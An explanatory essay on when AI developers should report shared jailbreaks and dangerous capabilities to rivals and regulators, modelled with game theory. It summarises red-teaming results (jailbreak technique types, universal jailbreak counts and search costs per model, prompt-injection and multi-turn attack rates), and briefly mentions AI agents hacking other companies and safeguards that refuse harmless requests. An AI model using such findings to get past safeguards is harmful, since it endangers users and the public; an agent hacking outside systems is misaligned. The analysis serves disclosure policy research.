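# When AI developers report vulnerabilities to rivals and regulators: the timing of coordinated disclosure

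## What is reported, to whom, and why timing is a choice

Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw first to those who can fix it and later to the public, on an agreed schedule. Software companies and security researchers worked out the practice over several decades, and AI developers are now adapting it to their models. The findings a developer could report include ways past a model's safeguards and a model's ability to do something seriously harmful.

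Suppose testers at one developer discover a jailbreak, a technique that gets an AI model to produce what its safeguards should block, and it also works on two rivals' models. The developer can fix its own model and say nothing, or it can tell the rivals, tell a regulator or publish. It might do several of these in turn, fixing its own model this week, telling the rivals next month and publishing after that, so it has to decide when to tell each party as well as whom to tell. Until the rivals learn of the technique, anyone else who discovers it can use it on their models.

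Telling a rival about a vulnerability is different from telling a regulator. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members signed a sharing agreement in March 2025. Its brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), separates voluntary, continuous information sharing from incident reporting. An incident report follows a specific event and usually goes one way, from company to authority, because a law or an order requires it. A jailbreak that a company's own testers found, and that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone, looks more like what the brief calls a precursor event, which the Forum would generally leave to voluntary sharing. The Forum's members would have to do the reporting, so they have an interest in which events require a report.

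### Jailbreaks, classifiers and dangerous capabilities

Some jailbreaks work only for a narrow kind of request, while a universal jailbreak works across a whole class of harmful requests. Universal jailbreaks are not especially rare. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques. A universal jailbreak for one company's model may not work on another's. When a jailbreak does work on both, one developer has something to tell the other.

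A major obstacle to a jailbreak is the safety classifier, a system that checks requests for signs of a forbidden subject and intervenes when it detects them. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, has classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model by training another on its answers. When one is triggered, the request goes to a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak.

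A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause large-scale harm. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) takes its definition from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. Many of the experts interviewed for the paper thought such definitions too vague. Vague definitions can lead a company to report far too much if it fears liability for staying silent, or to withhold a report if it doubts that legal protections cover it.

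### How software security came to do it

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has coordinated the disclosure of software vulnerabilities since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to CVD* defines coordinated disclosure as a process of gathering information from the people who find vulnerabilities, sharing it among stakeholders, and then making the flaws and their remedies known, including to the public.

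A finder reports a flaw to CERT/CC, which forwards it to the affected vendors as soon as it can so that they can work on a fix. Forty-five days after the initial report, CERT/CC publishes the flaw, whether or not a fix exists. It announced this rule in October 2000 and still follows it, but it will probably publish earlier if attackers are already using the flaw, and it will publish later if the fix requires changing a technical standard. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* justifies publishing unfixed flaws on the grounds that, without a responsible route to publication, people who discover flaws often feel they have no choice but to go public themselves to make the vendor act.

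The waiting period is called an embargo. CERT/CC's *Embargo Management Process Model* defines it as an informal agreement among the participants in a case to publish nothing about the vulnerability until some future time. Any participant can propose a date, and the others can accept or reject it. If someone proposes a new date during an embargo, the old one stays in force until everyone agrees to the change. A non-disclosure agreement, by contrast, is a binding contract, often with a reward or penalty attached.

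CERT/CC warns that an embargo is more likely to leak the more parties a case involves and the longer the embargo lasts. An embargo can also fail because someone outside the agreement finds the same flaw and publishes it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how the researcher Hyunwoo Kim negotiated a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions over a flaw known as Dirty Frag. Within hours, third parties who had independently discovered the same class of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch ready.

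The better-known figure of 90 days is only a custom, popularized by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. CERT/CC's *Choosing a Disclosure Policy* puts the normal range at 45 to 90 days and advises both sides to treat any stated period as the start of a negotiation. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the period open-ended by default for bugs OpenAI finds in other people's software.

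The 90-day custom is also ending. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero will cut its deadline from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* lowers the company's target from 90 days to 30 for serious bugs and 45 for the rest, for anything it reports from January 1, 2027. Both organisations give rediscovery as a reason. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, Anthropic said that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another. Google's *Expanding Transparency* provides some evidence for this, putting duplicate reports to the company's bug bounty program at 15 times the 2023 level. That figure is a count of duplicates, not their share of all reports, so part of the rise may only reflect an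 increase in total reports.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

A software bug usually has an owner, the vendor whose code contains it. With AI, the weakness may lie in the way everybody builds models. CERT/CC faced this problem when it published a note warning that inputs can be crafted to fool any classifier trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* asks whom one should have told. The inventors of the method had deployed nothing, and nobody had a list of the products that used it. A jailbreak that works on three companies' models is a milder case of the same problem, because the affected companies are easy to name. But each company has to make its own fix, and it can't start until it knows about the jailbreak.

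A good patch also removes a bug, whereas a fix for a jailbreak lowers its success rate. After the US government had forced Fable 5 off the market over a jailbreak, Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that stops the technique "in over 99% of cases", according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can close the account of someone who keeps trying, so this calculation illustrates the risk of repeated attempts rather than estimating it.

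Such fixes can also block legitimate requests. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the returning Fable 5 turns away some plainly harmless ones because Anthropic widened its safety margin. A developer that learns of a jailbreak from a rival must therefore decide how much ordinary use to give up, a decision the recipient of a normal bug report seldom faces.

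People disagree about how quickly a developer can fix a jailbreak. Google has said that disclosure programs are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Both could be right, since blocking one technique is easier than removing the weakness behind it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's narrower claim matters more for the timing of reports, because if a few examples are enough to build a defence, a rival that hears a month earlier can protect its users a month earlier.

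The ordinary reporting channels of software security don't cover much of this. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined 264 companies and found that 36% had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Among policies that addressed AI, jailbreaks were in scope 27% of the time, compared with 90% for traditional flaws. AI flaws are often harder to classify, report and fix because the systems behave probabilistically.

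Dangerous capabilities fit the software pattern worst of all. A model that can design a pathogen is not malfunctioning, so there is no faulty code to correct. Its developer can delay the release or put a classifier in front of it, but other developers' models may well reach the same ability later. Much of the useful response therefore comes from outside the company. O'Brien and colleagues propose a government coordinator that would take in reports of such capabilities and pass them to "defenders", meaning agencies and companies that could secure infrastructure or prepare countermeasures. An early report mainly gives these defenders time to act before the capability becomes public knowledge.

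### Discovery, report and publication

Any disclosure has three dates: discovery, when the finder learns of the flaw; the report, when the finder tells someone who can act on it; and publication, when the details become public. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) template, *Model Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, calls for a private report on discovery, which sets the "Notice Date". The "Publication Date" normally follows 90 days later, or sooner if a fix comes out.

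Everyday usage of "disclosed" is looser. Anthropic's public dashboard counted 5,087 vulnerabilities "disclosed" by November 2, 2026, meaning that they had been reported privately to the software's maintainers. Project Zero now publishes in two stages, under a trial that Willis (2025) announced. Within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team announces that the report exists and names the vendor, the product and the deadline. It publishes the technical details later.

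Nearly all the deadlines in these policies cover the time between report and publication. CERT/CC's 45 days and Google Project Zero's 90 both start when the bug is reported. Project Zero's public tracker, *Reporting Transparency*, lists the date of each report and the date its deadline expires, but not the date the team found the bug. The policies mostly set no fixed number of days between discovery and report, and instead use terms such as "immediately" (OpenSSF) and "as soon as possible" (Anthropic).

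This omission may do little harm when the finder is a security team whose only job is to report. It matters more when the finder sells a competing product and might prefer to keep quiet. The gap between discovery and report is the only one a developer controls alone, and outsiders can rarely see how long it lasted. For a dangerous capability, even the date of discovery is unclear, because a test can suggest the capability well before anyone at the company agrees that the model has it.

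### The ideas needed from game theory

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It applies here because the best day for one developer to report depends on when the others will. A player is anyone whose choice affects the result, such as a developer that could report the shared jailbreak. A strategy is a complete plan for whatever might happen, such as "report after three weeks unless a rival reports first".

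An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Suppose developers A and B both hold the finding, one report solves the problem for both, and each would rather report it than leave the flaw open for good. Then "A reports at once and B never does" is an equilibrium, because B gains nothing by also reporting and A knows that nobody else will report. The same is true with A and B swapped. The definition doesn't determine which of the two equilibria will occur, and neither is obviously fair.

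Private information is what one player knows and the others do not. Here it is mainly what a developer would lose by reporting and whether it has anything to report. A company that hears nothing from a rival can't tell whether the rival has found nothing or has found the same jailbreak and not reported it.

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate of someone else finding a jailbreak stays at 10% a week, and nobody else has found it after eight weeks, the chance that someone does in the ninth is still 10%. At that rate, the chance that nobody else has found it is about 64% after 30 days and about 26% after 90. This is roughly the reasoning behind the shorter software deadlines.

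Data on how often different people find the same flaw are scarce. The Decoder describes one suggestive case from software. The security researcher Himanshu Anand reported a flaw in an online store and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. That is about 1.8 reports a week, and if they arrived at a constant rate, the chance of at least one more in any given week would be about 84%. The rate probably wasn't constant, because a staff member who sorts such reports told Anand that once someone finds a flaw with an AI tool, near-identical reports follow in waves within days. The case is also a single bug that drew attention because so many people had found it. A developer with a new jailbreak has to guess how likely others are to find it. If the chance is 1% a week, the developer could wait a month and still have a 96% chance of being the only one to know, but at the online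 store's rate that chance would be close to zero.

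## Who pays for a report and who gains from it

When deciding whether to report a flaw, a developer considers the chance that someone else will find it. It also compares the cost of reporting, c, with the harm rate, d, which is what it loses each week the finding stays unreported. The cost c includes only what the developer would avoid by staying silent. This excludes most of the work of repairing its own model, which is about the same whether or not it tells anyone.

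### What a report costs

The largest potential harm to the developer is regulatory action against its product. According to F5's *adversarial tales*, the US order against Fable 5 kept the model off the market for 18 days, and a developer with a similar finding could reasonably fear the same.

A report also leaves a written record. To win a negligence suit, an injured person generally has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is easier to prove with a dated document describing the danger. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote legal scholars who warned in 2024 that "creating such a record might later help plaintiffs establish negligence". If a company writes up a jailbreak in March and somebody uses it in June, the plaintiff can use the document to show that the company knew about it, rather than having to argue that it should have known. A record can also help the defence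 if it shows that the company acted quickly.

Test notes are also evidence, so fear of a lawsuit can affect what a company writes down long before it considers telling anyone, though nobody has shown that this fear stopped a company from keeping a particular record. It can also give a company a reason not to answer an outsider's report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a universal jailbreak to SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, and got only an automated reply. Fear of liability would explain that, but so would a shortage of staff to answer email. There is clearer evidence that liability worries at least one developer. In April 2026 OpenAI testified in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to frontier AI, though it later backed away from the bill.

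Reputation matters because developers like to advertise that their models withstood outside testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that the companies also grade the severity of jailbreaks outsiders send them, and look better if the grades are low. A company can then use a low grade as an excuse not to tell anyone else.

Reporting also takes engineers' time. They have to reproduce the jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and answer the recipients' questions, probably while working on the fix.

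A developer that fixes a flaw quietly can decide how many harmless requests to block as a result. If a regulator is watching, it has reason to block more. Customers notice when harmless requests are refused, and some rankings now penalise it. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, scores models on answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones, because otherwise a model that refused everything would rank first.

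A report can also give rivals hints about the developer's models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that some jailbreak techniques worked broadly across the vulnerable models while others varied by model and subject. An account of what worked on one model therefore suggests which defences that model has. A report of a dangerous capability reveals more, because it shows what an unreleased model can do.

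### What a report brings, and to whom

The main benefit of a report is that every exposed developer can start on a fix sooner. Suppose a report ends the harm T weeks earlier than silence would, and n developers each lose d a week. Together they save n × d × T, but the reporter's own saving is only d × T. The reporter may also gain something that nobody else gets, such as credit with a regulator. Call that k. The reporter comes out ahead if

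d × T + k > c,

whereas the developers as a group come out ahead if

n × d × T + k > c.

Suppose a vulnerability costs each of four developers $1 million a week, and a report from one of them would shorten the harm by ten weeks. The report would save the group $40 million. If reporting costs $20 million and brings no other private gain, no developer reports, because it would pay $20 million to save itself $10 million. Neither the $40 million nor the $10 million includes what the public would save.

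The private gain k can include influence over the rules. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe how, after the government acted against Fable 5, Anthropic opened a reporting channel for cyber jailbreaks and worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for grading them. Anthropic did this under pressure, so the episode is weak evidence about whether the prospect of such influence would lead a company to volunteer a finding.

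Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, derives a similar shortfall in safety spending. In that analysis, a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses may invest too little in safety because the fees it negotiates don't fully pay it for the benefit to its customers. A developer that reports a flaw normally gets no fee from the rivals it helps.

### Why rivals can't see the cost

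The cost of reporting to a developer depends on information it keeps secret. Only the developer knows whether it plans to launch a new model next month with the same safeguards, in which case a report now could delay the launch. Its lawyers' estimate of what a lawsuit would cost is confidential, as are its contracts, which may oblige it to warn customers or compensate them when a service goes down. Outsiders also can't infer how well a model resists jailbreaks from its general ability. Davies's *State of Jailbreaks* reports an R² of 0.097 for the relationship, so scores on capability tests account for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance.

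Each developer can also gain by exaggerating what reporting would cost it. Suppose A and B share a flaw that will cost each of them $10 million if nobody reports it. Reporting would cost A $4 million and B $6 million. If A convinces B that its cost is $12 million, B concludes that A will never report, and B's best choice is to report the flaw itself and pay the $6 million. A then pays nothing. B knows A has this motive, so it will discount what A says. A could prove its cost only by showing its launch plans, legal advice and contracts to a competitor.

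### Three cases

The balance of costs and benefits depends on whose models have the flaw. The payoffs in the tables below are invented, on the assumption that a report ends the harm at once. They are in millions of dollars over ten weeks, with losses as negative numbers.

In the first case, only A's model has the flaw. A knows about it and has repaired what it can. B also knows, because its researchers test competitors' products. For example, researchers at Amazon, which has its own models, demonstrated the jailbreak that led to the order against Fable 5, according to F5.

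| Who tells the regulator | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 |
| B | −7 | +1 |
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |

A loses more when B reports because A then appears to have hidden the flaw. B gains a little credit and a few customers. A would most like nobody to report, but it would rather report than have B do it, so its choice depends on how likely B is to report. If B has a probability p of reporting within the ten weeks, A loses 7p on average by staying silent and 4 by reporting now. A therefore does better to report once p exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. If B has a 10% chance of reporting each week, p is 65% and A reports, but if the weekly chance is 1%, p is about 10% and A stays silent.

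Now suppose the flaw is in the model of another developer, C, and that A and B know about it but C doesn't. The reporter loses only 1 by warning C, since no regulator will act against the reporter's own product.

| Who warns C | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1 |
| Nobody, and C's customers leave for A and B | +2 | +2 |
| Nobody, and an incident at C brings rules for all | −3 | −3 |

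If C's customers would move to A and B, neither has a reason to warn C. If an incident at C would bring new rules for the whole industry, each would rather warn C and lose 1 than lose 3, but would prefer that the other give the warning. C's own losses could be far larger than any figure in the table, so it would gladly pay for the warning if it knew there was one to buy.

In the last case, everyone's model has the flaw. For now, assume that an incident at either company hurts both, so A can't end its losses by repairing only its own model. The harm rate is 1 a week for each, and a report costs 4.

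| Who reports | Payoff to A | Payoff to B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −4 |
| Nobody | −10 | −10 |

Each would rather report than let the flaw stay open for ten weeks, and each would much rather the other did it.

### Telling the two games apart

If a developer does better when another reports first than when it goes first itself, the game is a war of attrition, in which each waits for the other. If it does worse, the game is a preemption game, in which each has reason to hurry. When the flaw is in everyone's model, A gets 0 if B reports and −4 if A does, so the developers wait. When the flaw is only in A's model, A gets −7 if B reports and −4 if A does. B also does better by going first, so both have reason to hurry.

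The payoff when nobody reports also matters. A developer is in a war of attrition only if it would rather report than let the silence continue. When C's customers are moving to A and B, neither A nor B is waiting for the other to report, because neither wants a report. In a preemption game, a developer may do best if nobody reports but still hurry to report because it fears the other will. If A and B each trusted the other to keep quiet, both might do so.

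A regulator's treatment of latecomers can turn a waiting game into a race to report. Suppose it punishes any developer that knew of the shared flaw and let a rival report it. With a penalty of 3, waiting (−3) is still better than reporting (−4). With a penalty of 6, waiting is worse than reporting, so both developers have reason to hurry. But the regulator must be able to show that the latecomer knew of the flaw. The threat of negligence suits can make the penalty less effective, because a company that keeps few records for fear of being sued is also harder to catch.

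### How unequal the exposure is

A and B lose the same amount each week from the shared flaw, but real developers' exposure varies greatly. The best evidence of this is FAR.AI's July 2026 leaderboard, from which Barton-Cooper and Gleave drew their finding about two of four leading models.

Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. Examples include giving the model a persona, encoding the request and appealing to a false authority. The techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The team drew 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester built another 500. They tried the attacks on harmful requests in five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyber. To save money, they first ran each attack on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it failed on more than half. They ran the remaining attacks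 on 24 more requests and then on the full set of 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-built attacks | Cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
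| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates that an attacker would probably have to spend at least $14,000 if such a jailbreak exists. In Grok's weakest area, cyber, the cost was $24. These figures all assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would spend.

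More than three quarters of the expert-built attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and none did on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Reporting one of these jailbreaks would mainly help SpaceXAI, and perhaps Google. Anthropic and OpenAI would gain little directly, because their models already resist it. A tester at Anthropic who found one would be in A's position when only C has the flaw. Developers that are good at testing probably also tend to have good safeguards. If so, the developers best able to find jailbreaks often have the least to gain from reporting them.

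The number of jailbreaks is only a rough guide to the harm rate d, which also depends on how many people attack a model and how useful its answers are to them. Timm and colleagues did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. They also left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, though these are often the most effective against strong safeguards. Even if 1,000 random attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be up to about 0.3%. The automated graders missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in a check against human labels, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Every request was harmful, so the leaderboard does not penalize developers whose models refuse harmless ones.

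Earlier models showed a similar inequality. Testing also found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models. SpaceXAI eliminated the ten universal biological jailbreaks that the expert-built attacks had found in Grok 4.3, but Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other areas.

Later tests also find large differences, though smaller ones between Google and OpenAI. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards. In November 2026, it was 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical weapons, and 6.2% and 2.9% on biological weapons. In Gray Swan's public contest that month, the rates ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These figures can't show whether July's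 hundredfold gap has narrowed, because getting past a safeguard once is much easier than finding a universal jailbreak. F5's undated *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, which suggests that SpaceXAI's position may have improved.

The order also depends on the attack. Cisco tested 15 models with attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation, and Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) gives success rates from about 8% for one of Amazon's models to 88% for a version of Grok. Single-message attacks rarely worked on Anthropic's models, but these longer attacks succeeded between 11% and 16% of the time. Google did best on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, 15 attacks were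 enough to compromise Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. A developer may therefore gain little from a report about one technique but a lot from a report about another, which gives rivals some reason to trade findings.

### When a rival's weakness is an advantage

Some developers may have no reason to want a flaw reported, even if every AI model shares it. In Tsoy's model, a firm's profit falls when its own costs rise and grows when its competitors' costs rise, especially if their products are similar. Suppose two firms have very similar products (0.8 on the model's scale from 0 to 1) and costs of 0.3 each, where 1 is the most a buyer would pay. If a flaw raises both firms' costs to 0.4, Tsoy's formula implies that each loses 27% of its profit. If one firm then repairs its own product and doesn't tell the other, its profit is 20% higher than before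 the flaw, while its rival's is 42% lower. Telling the rival how to make the same repair would remove that 20% gain.

So once a developer fixes a flaw it shares with a rival, the flaw can become the rival's alone, and reporting it means giving up that advantage. The size of the advantage depends on how similar the products are. At a similarity of 0.2, the firm that keeps quiet gains only 3%. Tsoy's competing firms are businesses that use an AI model, and the flaws are everyday errors, so the percentages illustrate the incentive and are not estimates for AI developers.

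The industry's own severity scale could create a similar incentive. The Frontier Model Forum has drafted a system for rating cyber jailbreaks and is taking comments until December 21, 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain if existing models or tools already offer an attacker the same help. This is a sensible way to measure added danger, but it means a competitor's weak safeguards can lower the rating of a jailbreak of a developer's own model.

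The main counterargument, made by FAR.AI, is that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so everyone's security depends heavily on the weakest models within reach. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a case from May 2026 in which Claude refused to help draft a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more transmissible, and the user then turned to less restricted models. The refusal kept Anthropic from providing the help, but the user may still have got it from another model.

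Whether the stronger developer loses anything by this depends largely on whether an incident at another developer leads to rules for all developers. In the example of the flaw in C's model, let q be the chance that silence leads to such rules and 1 − q the chance that it only sends C's customers to A and B. Silence is then worth 2(1 − q) − 3q = 2 − 5q to A, and warning C is worth −1, so warning C is better for A only if q is above 60%.

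One company has faced limits soon after trouble at another. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that weeks after the order against Fable 5, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners. The government wanted time to assess GPT-5.6's capabilities, so it might have made the same request if Fable 5 had caused no trouble. *AISN #79* (Hiscott and colleagues) reports that members of Congress also demanded urgent action in August after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into other companies. Because both developers were involved, those incidents can't show how much a company with a clean record would suffer for a rival's failure.

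## Waiting for another developer to report first

When every developer's model has the same flaw, each developer would rather report it than leave it unfixed, but would much prefer that a rival report it. Biologists and economists have modeled such standoffs since the 1970s to predict how long they last and who gives in first.

### From animal displays to public goods

The war of attrition began as a theory of animal behaviour. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, analysed contests in which two animals display at each other without fighting, and the one that keeps going longer wins. The winner spends as much time and energy on the contest as the loser.

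Suppose the prize is worth v and every animal persists for the same length of time. If that time is short, an animal that holds out slightly longer wins every contest. If persisting that long costs more than half of v, an animal that gives up at once does better than the others, because they win only half their contests. So no fixed length of time is stable. In the stable behaviour, each animal gives up unpredictably, at a constant hazard rate, and the chance that it will bear a cost greater than x is e^(−x/v). On average it gains nothing, the same as if it gave up immediately. As supporting evidence, Maynard Smith cited a study of Siamese fighting fish in which contests varied widely in length and the eventual winners and losers behaved alike until near the end.

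An animal in a waiting contest gains nothing by revealing how long it means to last. Maynard Smith pointed out that if contestants could settle the matter by announcing their intentions, the only rational announcement would be that they will go on for ever. Rivals have the same reason to discount what a developer tells them about its costs.

A visible difference between the contestants can end the contest at once, even if it has no bearing on who would win a long one. For example, if later arrivals always retreat from earlier ones, no animal can gain by breaking the rule. Developers could adopt a similar convention, such as having the company with the oldest affected model report. The convention has to be based on something all of them can see, such as a release date, rather than the date on which a company discovered the flaw.

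The economists Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson later generalised the idea in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* (1988). In their game, two players each want the other to concede first, and each gets less from conceding the longer they wait. A shared flaw meets the second condition because harm builds up while the developers wait.

The version closest to reporting comes from *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984), which studies a public good, something that benefits a whole group once one member provides it, such as killing a dragon. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) summarises the model as one where everyone values the good equally but has a different, private cost of providing it. People with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost volunteers first, but only after a delay that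 hurts everyone.

*The Generalized War of Attrition* (Klemperer and Bulow, 1999) models N + K firms competing for N prizes, which allows any number of winners and losers. If n developers hold the same finding and one of them must report it, the prize is getting to stay silent, and there are n − 1 prizes. *Wars of Attrition*, a set of lecture notes by Levin (2004), compares this case to penguins standing at the water's edge until one jumps in and the rest find out whether there are sharks.

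### Known and equal costs

Suppose n developers hold the same finding. Each loses d a week until somebody reports, any of them would lose c by reporting, and all of them know these figures. As in the two-developer case, any one of them could report at once in equilibrium, but identical developers have no way to tell which of them it should be. If they all follow the same strategy, each must report at a random time, as the animals do in Maynard Smith's model.

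A developer will leave its timing to chance only if reporting now and reporting slightly later are equally good. Let H be the combined hazard rate of the other developers' reports. Waiting for a short time dt costs d × dt in further harm. It saves c if another developer reports in that time, which has probability H × dt. The cost and the saving balance when

H × c = d, or H = d/c.

If H were higher, every developer would wait, and nobody would be reporting at that rate. If it were lower, every developer would want to report immediately. The n − 1 others contribute equally to H, so each developer reports at a hazard rate of d/((n − 1)c). The hazard rate for all n together is nd/((n − 1)c), and the average delay is the inverse of that:

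average delay = (n − 1)c/(nd).

Suppose d is $1 million a week and c is $8 million. The others' combined hazard rate must then be one eighth, or 12.5% a week. With two developers, each reports at that rate, so their combined rate is 25% a week and the first report takes four weeks on average. With six developers, each reports at 2.5% a week, so their combined rate is 15% and the average delay is 6.7 weeks. As the number of developers grows, the average delay approaches eight weeks, because each developer's own rate approaches zero while the others' combined rate stays at 12.5%. The chance that nobody has reported after ten weeks is about 8% with two developers and 22% with six.

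The average also doesn't show how much the wait would vary from one finding to the next. With a constant hazard rate, a report is more likely in the first week than in any later week, but some waits are very long. An outsider who saw one flaw reported after two days and a similar one after four months could not conclude that the companies had behaved differently.

On average, the developers gain nothing by waiting, because the harm they suffer in the meantime uses up what they save when a rival reports first. With six developers, each loses an average of $6.7 million to the continuing harm and has a one-in-six chance of paying $8 million to report, which adds $1.3 million. The total is $8 million, the same as it would have lost by reporting on the first day. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, finds the same for two players, each of whom expects a payoff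 equal to the value of the good minus the cost of providing it. Together, the six developers lose an average of $48 million, compared with $8 million if one of them had reported at once.

### Costs that rivals can't see

Real developers differ in how much a report would cost them, and they have reasons to hide that cost. Suppose each developer's cost is drawn independently from the same distribution. F(x) is the chance that a developer's cost is at most x, and f(x) is the density, so f(x)dx is the chance that the cost lies between x and x + dx. Each developer knows the distribution and its own cost, but not its rivals' costs.

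Let T(c) be the week in which a developer with cost c reports if nobody else has done so. Assume for now that T rises with c. If nobody has reported by week T(x), everybody can conclude that all costs are above x. Given this, the chance that a particular rival's cost is between x and x + dx is f(x)dx/(1 − F(x)). Developers with costs in that interval would report over a span of T′(x)dx weeks, where T′ is the slope of T. Each rival's hazard rate is therefore f(x)/((1 − F(x))T′(x)).

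A developer whose cost is exactly x must be indifferent at that moment, so the n − 1 rivals' combined hazard rate must equal d/x. Rearranging gives

T′(x) = ((n − 1)/d) × x f(x)/(1 − F(x)),

and adding up these steps from the lowest possible cost gives

T(c) = ((n − 1)/d) × ∫ x f(x)/(1 − F(x)) dx, from the lowest cost to c.

Levin derives the same equation for a contest over prizes, with the prize's value in place of the saved cost. The assumption that T rises with c also holds. When a developer with cost x is indifferent between reporting and waiting, a developer with a higher cost has more to save and so prefers to wait, while one with a lower cost would have reported already. Developers no longer need to choose at random. Each plans to report on a definite date, which looks random to its rivals only because they don't know its cost.

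Now let costs be uniform between zero and $20 million, so that every amount in the range is equally likely, and keep d at $1 million a week. With c in millions of dollars, the integral works out to

T(c) = (n − 1) × (20 ln(20/(20 − c)) − c) weeks.

For a developer with a cost of $8 million, the expression in brackets is 10.2 − 8 = 2.2. The developer waits 2.2 weeks if it has one rival and 11.1 weeks if it has five.

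Each developer plans to wait longer when it has more rivals, because any one of them might have a lower cost and report first. Even so, the first report arrives after an average of 2.4 weeks with six developers, compared with 3.3 weeks with two. The developer with the lowest cost reports first, and the lowest of six costs is usually much smaller than the lower of two. A developer with five rivals and a cost of $8 million plans to report in week 11, but it has to do so only if all five have higher costs. The chance of that is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, compared with 60% when it has only one rival.

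A short calculation makes the two effects separate. The average delay is the integral of T′(x) × (1 − F(x))ⁿ, since the standoff reaches cost x only if all n costs are above it. Substituting for T′ gives

average delay = ((n − 1)/n) × (expected lowest cost)/d.

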